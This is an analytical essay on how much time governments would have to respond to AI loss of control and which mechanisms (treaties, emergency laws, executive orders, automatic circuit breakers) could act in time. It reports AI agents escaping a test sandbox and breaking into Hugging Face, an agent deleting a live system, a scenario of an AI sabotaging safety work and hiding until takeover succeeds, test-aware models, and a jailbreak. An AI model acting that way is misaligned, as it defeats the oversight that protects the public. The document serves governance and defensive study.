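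Shipping law shows that treaty changes can take effect faster when silence counts as consent. Changes to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea needed the explicit acceptance of two-thirds of its parties, and none of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Under the 1974 treaty, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough countries object. A new security code for ships and ports, which governments adopted in December 2002, took effect under this procedure in July 2004. However, a country can become bound because a ministry overlooked a letter, and its parliament may never vote on the change. A determined opponent can also still block a change if a single objection is enough.

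A deadline with a default sets in advance what happens if nobody agrees in time. In Tsebelis's terms, it changes the policy that every proposal has to beat. If last year's budget continues automatically, anyone who likes it can wait. The US Congress has a harsher default, since much of the government closes if it does not agree on funding, but that threat did not prevent a 43-day shutdown in late 2025. A default puts pressure to agree on the people it hurts. A rule that AI systems stay switched off until governments agree otherwise would therefore put pressure on very different people from a rule that they stay on.

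Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. The World Trade Organization removed that veto by making rulings take effect by default within 60 days, unless every member agrees to reject them or one side appeals. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and the United States began blocking new appointments in 2017. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case, so a losing country can now block a ruling by filing an appeal that cannot be heard.

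## The time between a first warning and the point of no return

A delay of one month matters little if a threat takes two years to become irreversible, but it is fatal if the threat takes a week. If the first detectable sign appears at time *S* and the point of no return comes at time *N*, the response window of premise 3 is

*W* = *N* − *S*.

People living through the events would struggle to put a date on either end.

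### When the window opens

Almost every event leaves a trace in some computer log, so "detectable" needs a narrow definition. Here it means existing monitoring would have shown the sign to someone who looked. Better monitoring therefore moves *S* earlier and lengthens the window, even if the threat stays the same.

After the first warning sign, people can lose time because they don't notice it, because they doubt or misread it, or because they know they are under attack but not who is responsible. All three delays happened in the OpenAI incident of 2026, when more than 1,000 agents exchanged secret messages.

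Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task found that it could write files to a shared internal server. Other agents soon began using the server as a message board. On 4 July, 57 days after the first sign, their activity overloaded the server and caused an outage.

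OpenAI then revoked the credentials the agents had obtained, deleted the messages and repaired the flaw they had used. This fixed the security fault, but the agents' behaviour was the larger problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents later found a different flaw, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and an outside contractor investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a message board.

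Hugging Face knew about the break-in before it knew who was behind it, as the SC Media UK headline *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* suggests. OpenAI found out almost by accident when, according to Willison, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

OpenAI explains the intrusion as a by-product of agents trying to solve their test problems. The incident is good evidence of how long a warning sign can go unnoticed, but it reveals little about *N*, because the agents were not trying to take power.

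Experts may also disagree about whether an event is a warning sign. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about detecting loss of control. They report that an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents of worrying AI behaviour, but nobody has confirmed a case of loss of control. In one incident they describe, from December 2025, Amazon's cloud division gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix, and the agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Engineers might disagree about whether that was an early warning or an ordinary software accident. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says policymakers have no "actionable, shared understanding" of what loss of control means, so they have no agreed way to settle such a disagreement.

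### When the window closes

The point of no return is harder to date because it depends on what people could still have done, which no instrument measures. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, places it in December 2027, "in retrospect". In the story, nothing alarming happens that month. The economy is booming, politics is friendlier, and people have impressive new apps. The AI does not attack openly until mid-2030, about two and a half years after the point of no return.

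Economic statistics might not reveal the point of no return either. In a review of his own earlier forum post, Kokotajlo argues that it could come well before or well after growth in world output speeds up, but will probably come before.

Control could also be lost gradually. Suppose the best available response has a 90% chance of working in the first month, 60% in the second, 20% in the third and none after that. The window, *N*, is three months long, but a government that waited until the third month would have only a 20% chance of success. The practical deadline is therefore earlier than *N*.

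### Sudden, visible and gradual takeovers

In a sudden takeover, a concealed system gains what it needs before anyone suspects it. Bollinger and colleagues describe a "power-seeking agent" that escapes from its original environment and acquires resources on its own. They think current systems have not fully demonstrated the necessary abilities but are rapidly getting closer. If such an agent hid well, the first detectable sign might be the attack itself, leaving hours or days to respond. If the agent had already gained a decisive advantage by then, *W* would be zero or negative.

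New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so an AI could take over soon after the first warning only if it had prepared in secret for a long time or relied entirely on systems people had already built. The shorter the open phase of a takeover, the more the AI must have done beforehand without leaving detectable signs.

*AI 2027* is the best-known dated scenario in which at least insiders can see capability growing. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, has AI that codes better than any human by March 2027. By September, 300,000 copies of its Agent-4 system are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. An older model then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as though Agent-4 had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover.

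An employee leaks the safety team's memo in October. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor loyal to itself. December is probably the last month when people could have regained control. The window is about three months if counted from the September evidence, or about six if counted from June, when AI was already producing a year of algorithmic progress each month.

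The scenario supports the argument from speed less than its pace might suggest. The committee could have stopped Agent-4 about a month after the evidence appeared. The decision would have gone the other way if two members had changed their votes. In the story's alternative ending, which starts from the same vote, people stay in control. The committee chose to continue mainly because a Chinese competitor was two months behind. In November, China offered large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and the American president turned the offer down.

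In November 2025 the writers added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 the group had raised its estimate to about 75%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then changed their minds because of METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they infer from the study that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That puts this acceleration about five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive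 in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched, writes that many of the scenario's specific predictions now seem close to reality.

This evidence supports the scenario's pace much more than its three-month window. The window also depends on Agent-4 having a goal of gaining power, hiding that goal for a while, and then leaving clues that a weaker model can find. AI progress could match the scenario's calendar exactly without any of this happening.

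A gradual transfer of power to AI gives no single warning. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people hand over important decisions to AI, lose much of their own ability to act, and finally lose any realistic way to take the decisions back. For example, a tax office might let an AI system settle routine cases, then difficult ones, then appeals. Every step might save money. Fifteen years later, the last officials who could do the work without the system might have retired.

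Bollinger and colleagues consider this kind of drift the nearer-term priority because it requires only abilities that AI already has. Several of their interviewees' observations suggest that operators check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, so investigators would have to watch the operators as well as the agent. Budgets, purchasing records and regulatory filings could supply some of the evidence.

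This window could last years or decades, long enough to pass ordinary laws and perhaps agree on treaties. People might still fail to act in time because no particular day would give them a reason to start. A hostile AI could exploit this. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AI mostly follows the rules after December 2027, gives excellent advice and lets officials become dependent on it.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

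The research organisation RAND has tested how American officials might use a short window. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had different players, who took the roles of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, while a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials of that rank, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

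The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, about a week later in the game, investigators confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

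In the first turn, players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that ideally included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China immediately to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly do while mobilising against China.

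Wrongly blaming China would waste time, and mobilising against it would damage the relationship officials would need if the culprit turned out to be an AI. Waiting for proof would avoid that mistake but give the agents another week to spread. The players also said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, which would make a wrong guess more harmful.

They looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Officials could begin these measures before attribution, which would shorten the response time by a week.

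Players in every run doubted that the government could shut down connected machines on a large scale, and they did not know which ones to shut down first. The government would need help from the companies that built and operated the machines, some of them abroad. One group noted that a rogue AI might have compromised the phone and internet systems needed to organise a shutdown. In every run, international cooperation seemed essential but hard to set up so quickly, and players wanted a back channel to China in place beforehand.

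By the second turn of RAND's game, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely. If they were right, the window for responding had lasted about a week or less. But the game's designers chose both the week and the extent of the spread, so the game does not measure how long agents would really take to spread that far. It is more useful as evidence of how the players chose to respond, although a two-hour discussion among 50 people, most of them analysts, is only a rough guide to how a real cabinet would act.

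In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND, 2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for officials to decide when an incident had become an emergency. They also found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Most detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

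The gap has not closed since. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), participants still listed escalation thresholds among the things governments should agree on before a crisis. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

Governments have made some preparations for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI in September 2025. Having an emergency category helps officials know whom to call, but they still have to decide when an event qualifies.

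### An adversary that chooses its moment

Unlike a fire or an earthquake, a planning adversary can wait until the emergency services are at their weakest. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI could attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps gaining influence until they no longer can.

The time between the first visible sign of an attack and the point of no return depends partly on how fast the defenders are, because an AI could stay hidden until it is able to finish before they respond. Suppose officials need 17 days to respond to an open attack and an AI would need 30 days to complete a takeover, so attacking now would fail. If the AI first spends several months quietly gaining access to more computers, it might need only 10 days and succeed. If officials cut their response time to 5 days, a patient AI could stay hidden until it needed only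 4.

Faster institutions would still help, because they would force the AI to hide for longer. If investigators have an independent chance *q* of discovering it each day, the chance that they find it within *T* days is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*.

If they had a 1% chance of finding it each day, they would find it within 30 days about 26% of the time, within 90 days about 60%, and within a year about 97%. At 0.1% per day, their chance over a year would be only 31%. A quicker response therefore helps most when detection is reasonably good.

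A dangerous AI may not be able to wait as long as it would like, because its developer might replace it with a new model or a rival AI might become stronger. A system facing replacement could act early, despite a poor chance of success, and give people more time between the first warning and the point of no return. Much of the disagreement about sudden takeovers is about whether a dangerous AI could wait without losing its chance.

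Safety tests are meant to find such a system before it acts, but they work poorly if the AI recognises them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

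If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and never flags a safe one, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 2%. But if a dangerous model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, the test catches it only about 3% of the time, and a pass reduces the chance of danger only to 9.7%.

That is a pessimistic case, because a model that suspects a test may behave no differently. AISI's figure also does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. Repeating the test can help too. If the model had an independent 4% chance of being fooled each time, 100 tests would catch it about 98% of the time. But if the model recognized every test by the same clue, repetition would add nothing.

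### Which responses arrive in time

The table compares windows of one hour, three days, three months and two years with the response times found earlier. Every response except the automatic cut-off includes a week to detect and attribute the threat, as in the Robot Insurgency exercise.

An automatic cut-off disconnects machines when a sensor detects a specified event. The table's assumed time for an executive order, which a president can sign without a vote in Congress, is one to seven days for drafting plus one to three days to carry it out. For an emergency statute, the assumed time is six days (as for Britain's Coronavirus Act) to 45 days (as for the USA PATRIOT Act), plus a week to carry out the measure. For an ordinary law, it is the EU's average of 17 months at first reading, plus six months before the law begins to apply. For a treaty, it is the time New START took.

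| Response | Response time | One hour | Three days | Three months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cut-off | Minutes | In time | In time | In time | In time |
| Executive order | 9 to 17 days | Too late | Too late | In time | In time |
| Emergency statute | 20 to 59 days | Too late | Too late | In time | In time |
| Ordinary law | About 23 months | Too late | Too late | Too late | Barely in time |
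| Treaty | About 21 months, before carrying it out | Too late | Too late | Too late | In time only if quickly carried out |

The automatic cut-off does well in the table partly because it is assumed to work. It would fail if no sensor had been designed to detect the first sign, or if the AI had already copied itself to machines the cut-off can't reach.

An executive order could also fit into a three-day window if officials had drafted it beforehand and were willing to sign it before they knew who was responsible. One day to notice the threat and sign the order and another to carry it out would be enough. The no-regret measures in RAND's exercise suit such an order because they make sense whoever is responsible.

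A treaty would take more than three months even with exceptional luck. The 1963 test ban took 87 days from the start of the final talks to entry into force. With a week added for attribution, a treaty that fast would still miss the deadline by about three days. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, warns that complete improvisation is "likely to be too protracted for an AI crisis". It recommends preparing tools for particular situations so that a response does not have to wait for a comprehensive treaty.

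In the three-month column, about 34 days would remain if nobody noticed the warning sign for 57 days, as happened at OpenAI. That would be enough time for an executive order and the faster emergency statutes, but not the slower ones.

Nobody would know during the crisis which of the four windows applied. If all four were equally likely, ordinary laws would arrive in time in at most one case out of four, and executive orders in two. Passing ordinary laws in 12 months instead of 23 would not add another case, though it would make the two-year case much safer. Preparing an executive order for use within two days would raise its total from two cases to three. Real windows could fall between these four lengths, so smaller improvements would sometimes be enough, but a legislature can't prepare for a three-day window just by working somewhat faster.

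### Whether warnings would come and be heeded

Optimists expect warnings because weak AI systems come before strong ones, and weak ones make mistakes. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server that they were using in secret, a mistake that a careful conspirator would have avoided. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace that outsiders could look for, including agents that do far more than a task requires. Their interviewees put the most trust in watching network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models.

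They also acknowledge that open sources alone cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Private companies hold the most informative records, and outsiders can see much less of an AI that runs entirely on local machines. A capable adversary would also try to avoid leaving the traces described in a published list of warning signs. Clear warnings are therefore most likely to come from systems that are not yet very dangerous, and least likely to come from one that is ready to take over.

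Officials may miss even a clear warning among many others. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Suppose investigators review 300 suspicious incidents in a year, one of which is the start of a real takeover, and their method flags 90% of real threats and 5% of harmless incidents. The method would produce about 15 false alarms, so a flagged incident would have only about a 6% chance of being real, and an official who ignored it would usually be right. In *AI 2027*, people dismiss the later warnings partly because earlier fears about AI never came true.

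People do sometimes heed a warning. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing around the start of October.

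AISI could pause on its own authority, and it lost only some weeks of research by doing so. A company that paused its best model might lose customers to a competitor, and a government that shut down data centres might interrupt hospitals and banks. AISI's pause is encouraging evidence that institutions will take precautions that disrupt little, but much weaker evidence that they will take more disruptive ones. Officials would probably accept serious disruption after an attack that killed people, which gives an adversary that plans ahead a strong reason to avoid such an attack until late in its plan.

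Warnings from weaker systems are still valuable if people use them to prepare. Lifland and colleagues treat the recent acceleration in research as such a warning, and call for developers to pause or slow down substantially. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If AI that can replace human researchers arrives by the end of 2027, as they expect, governments had less than 14 months to act when that forecast was made. They could pass an emergency statute in that time, but an average European law or a treaty as quick as New START would take longer.

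## Authority delegated in advance and automatic triggers

Officials can act within a three-day window if they already have the power to do so, and a machine can respond within a one-hour window if somebody has already set it up. In both cases people deliberate before the event, which premise 5 rules out. *Delegated authority* is power that a legislature or head of government gives someone in advance to use at their own discretion, such as a fire officer's power to order everyone out of a building. With an *automatic trigger*, such as a sprinkler, people choose a measurement and a consequence beforehand, and nobody decides again when the measurement arrives.

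Delegating authority in advance lets an official act without waiting for drafting, debates and votes, but the official still needs time to understand what is happening. An automatic trigger removes that delay too, but it also means nobody can catch a sensor error before the response begins.

### Who could launch if the president was dead

In the 1950s, American planners feared that a Soviet attack would kill the president or cut his communications before he could order a reply. In May 1957, President Eisenhower approved advance authority for senior commanders to use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States or its forces if there was no time to get a decision from the president. The commanders had detailed instructions by the end of 1959. The president could overrule a commander he could reach, but when he couldn't reach them, a reply would take as long as one commander needed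 to decide.

No commander ever used this authority, but it spread further than Washington realised. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific command as a RAND analyst, later wrote that its admiral had passed similar authority to officers below him. Ellsberg also found that radio contact between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of most days. During a crisis, an officer could have mistaken ordinary radio trouble for the destruction of Washington. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own, but Kennedy left the arrangement in place.

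The Soviet Union combined automation with delegation in its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985. Former Soviet officers say the system left the final decision to people, despite its reputation as a doomsday machine that would fire by itself. By their account, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and its links to the military leadership were dead, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country radioing launch orders to the surviving missiles.

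Leaders could therefore stop Perimeter by leaving it off or by staying in contact, and the duty officers could refuse to launch. The final step would take minutes, though public accounts give no firm time for the earlier steps. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made a hasty war less likely because leaders who doubted a warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and they died. This good argument applies beyond nuclear weapons, because a reliable automatic response can give people more time to think.

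Perimeter has no publicly known accidental launch, but most of what outsiders know about it comes from a handful of former officials. The Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American attack.

### Reactors that shut themselves down

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically, or "scrams", when its instruments detect a danger such as excess power, high pressure or a loss of coolant. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The shutdown signal cuts the current, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. A power cut has the same effect. Operators can start a shutdown by hand, but they normally can't cancel one that has begun.

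At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the instruments sent the signal to shut down the reactor, but the circuit breakers stuck. Operators shut it down by hand about 25 seconds later. Investigators then found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual shutdown button at almost the same moment.

In 1986, the Chernobyl operators switched off several automatic protections for a test. When they pressed the emergency button, the control rods took about 18 seconds to enter the core fully, and their graphite tips briefly increased the reaction. At Fukushima in 2011, the automatic shutdown worked as soon as the earthquake struck. But reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, at first about 6% or 7% of full power, and three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the cooling.

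Needless shutdowns were once common. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and now has fewer than one. Operators reduced the number mainly by fixing the faults that caused the shutdowns. They could tolerate the trigger in the meantime because a needless shutdown usually means losing only a day or two of electricity.

### Five seconds in Chicago

American exchanges adopted automatic trading halts after October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. Under current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Nobody has to approve a halt. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

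The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 did not trigger any of the market-wide trading halts, because prices did not fall far enough. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund's program began selling $4.1 billion worth of futures, contracts tied to the level of the share index. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and sold them to one another. In one 14-second period, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Other buyers withdrew and the price plunged.

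At 2:45:28, a separate mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in those futures for five seconds because the waiting orders would have moved the price beyond a preset range. No official could have considered a halt in time, and few would have thought of one that lasted only five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

The pause applied only to the futures, though, and many individual shares kept falling. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards. Regulators then extended automatic pauses to individual shares.

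China's automatic trading halt made a stock market fall worse in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day, so investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. People change their behaviour when they know about a trigger, and a hostile AI could too. It could stay just below the threshold, or set the trigger off repeatedly until annoyed operators disabled it.

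### When most alarms are false

Suppose a monitoring system makes one check a day and wrongly raises the alarm once in 1,000 days. It watches for an event that happens once in 50 years, and catches it 90% of the time. Fifty years contain about 18,260 days, so the system will produce about 18 false alarms in that time and an average of 0.9 real ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 18.3) ≈ 5%.

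The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

| False alarms per check | False alarms in 50 years | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 183 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 83% |

Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days, and these errors are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. About 98% of joint alarms would then be real, although the pair would catch only 81% of real events. The protection against false alarms is much weaker if the detectors share a fault.

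An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth acting on. The system above would fire about 19 times in 50 years and catch an average of 0.9 disasters. Acting on every alarm is therefore worthwhile if a disaster would do more than about 21 times as much harm as acting once. A five-second trading pause easily meets that condition, and disconnecting a data centre for an hour might too. Launching nuclear missiles does not, because a launch on a false alarm could cause the disaster that the system is supposed to deter.

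The Soviet Union had such a false alarm on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system, so he reported a malfunction. Ground radar later confirmed that nothing was coming. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

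Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. He couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a report of five missiles, so claims that he alone prevented a nuclear war go too far. But if the satellites had been linked automatically to the missiles, nobody could have questioned the report before a launch. Petrov's main reason for doubting it, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, didn't come from the satellite data.

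Automatic triggers suit actions that people can quickly undo. Stock exchanges can cancel absurd trades and operators can restart a reactor, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Whether an action can be undone also depends on who it affects. The owner of a data centre can reconnect it after an hour offline, but the harm to a patient whose treatment relied on it may be permanent.

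### Circuit breakers and escalation for AI

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a response plan with a similar division. An accidental loss of control might begin when many AI agents interact faster than people can supervise and use up electricity or money in a runaway competition. None of the agents is trying to defeat the response, so breaking the connections between them should end the problem. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures that people install beforehand and can reset quickly. At a single company, these could include kill switches, limits on how many decisions an AI makes per minute, and points where it must wait for human approval. Governments could prepare to separate parts of the national network.

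Against an AI that deliberately resists control, he recommends increasingly drastic measures targeting what an AI needs to operate widely: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Officials would authorise each step, with higher levels of government approving the more drastic ones, and would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures by how much damage they would do. The mildest affect at most a single data centre, while more severe ones shut down cloud regions or parts of the network. The most extreme cut off power and production, which could endanger billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He suggests using a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. He generally opposes automatic triggers for the most extreme measures because of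 false alarms. But he makes an exception for incidents in which people can no longer order a shutdown, and suggests that operators might shut systems down by default if they could not reach anyone in charge. This resembles Perimeter, except that it would shut down power stations rather than launch missiles.

Gruetzemacher wants officials to authorise each step when an AI is hostile, even though that is the case in which time is likely to be shortest. He acknowledges that some incidents could move faster than human decisions. He leaves out detection and verification, so he does not explain how anyone would tell an accident from an attack. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players learned only after a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

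Using the mildest measures automatically in both cases, and letting officials decide whether to go further, could reduce the problem. If a data centre disconnected itself for an hour after a suspicious event, officials would have that hour to investigate. This would work only if the disconnection stopped the AI from acting, and a well-prepared AI might already have copies elsewhere.

Reconnecting is also risky. Gruetzemacher imagines a hostile AI that splits its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and hides them on many home devices. A small program monitors the news and restarts the AI once governments relax their restrictions. A person should therefore have to approve reconnection, even if disconnection is automatic. If the disconnecting mechanism breaks, Gruetzemacher wants the system to stay disconnected, like a reactor whose control rods drop when the power fails.

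He also recommends preparing for the harm that shutdowns would cause. Leaders who know the country has backup power and reserves of food and medicine will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown when they need one. An AI considering a takeover would then have more reason to believe that they would order it.

China included AI security in its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that the country's emergency guide for generative AI follows the four phases of its general emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The guide sets out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

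It also recommends automated monitoring of AI models' inputs and outputs, but it is not binding. Zhang and colleagues find that the country's current measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, not catastrophes. Including AI in a plan prepares officials to respond, but it doesn't give anyone a working way to shut a system down.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the US government showed how fast it could use its existing powers against an AI model. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology, and under its rules, giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence from that moment on. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such letters avoid the delay of public rulemaking,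 and that the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of a model with exceptional hacking ability, on Tuesday 9 June. It had safeguards meant to stop users from accessing that ability. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past some of Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic.

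US officials learned of the jailbreak partly by chance. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday during a call with White House officials scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had contacted officials by Friday morning.

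An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified threat to national security. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the models without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

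Delegated authority let the government act well within a three-day window. Bessent heard about the jailbreak on Thursday, and the models were offline by Friday night, less than five hours after the letter. An average federal rule takes about four years, and even the hypothetical executive order described earlier would have taken more than a week.

The department saved time by omitting steps that might have caught a mistake. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter of this kind. Outsiders had no chance to comment, and according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter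 gave no details of the security concern.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who uses Fable over the internet never sees its weights or source code, so the department would struggle to show that Anthropic had released any technology to them. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

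The two sides gave incompatible accounts of the danger. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government issued the order "reluctantly" (also reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

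Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also used Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but government testers could have checked it within days. Officials had a broader worry. One told Axios that they did not see other models as national security threats because those models were less capable than Mythos. If a jailbreak gave access to some of Fable's capabilities, officials might reasonably have wondered what a better one would unlock.

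Some people suspected a political motive for the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Rozenshtein notes that the defense secretary publicly celebrated the June order. But Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls even before Fable's release. Officials were alarmed that Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Because nobody had to write down the reasons for the order and defend them, outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

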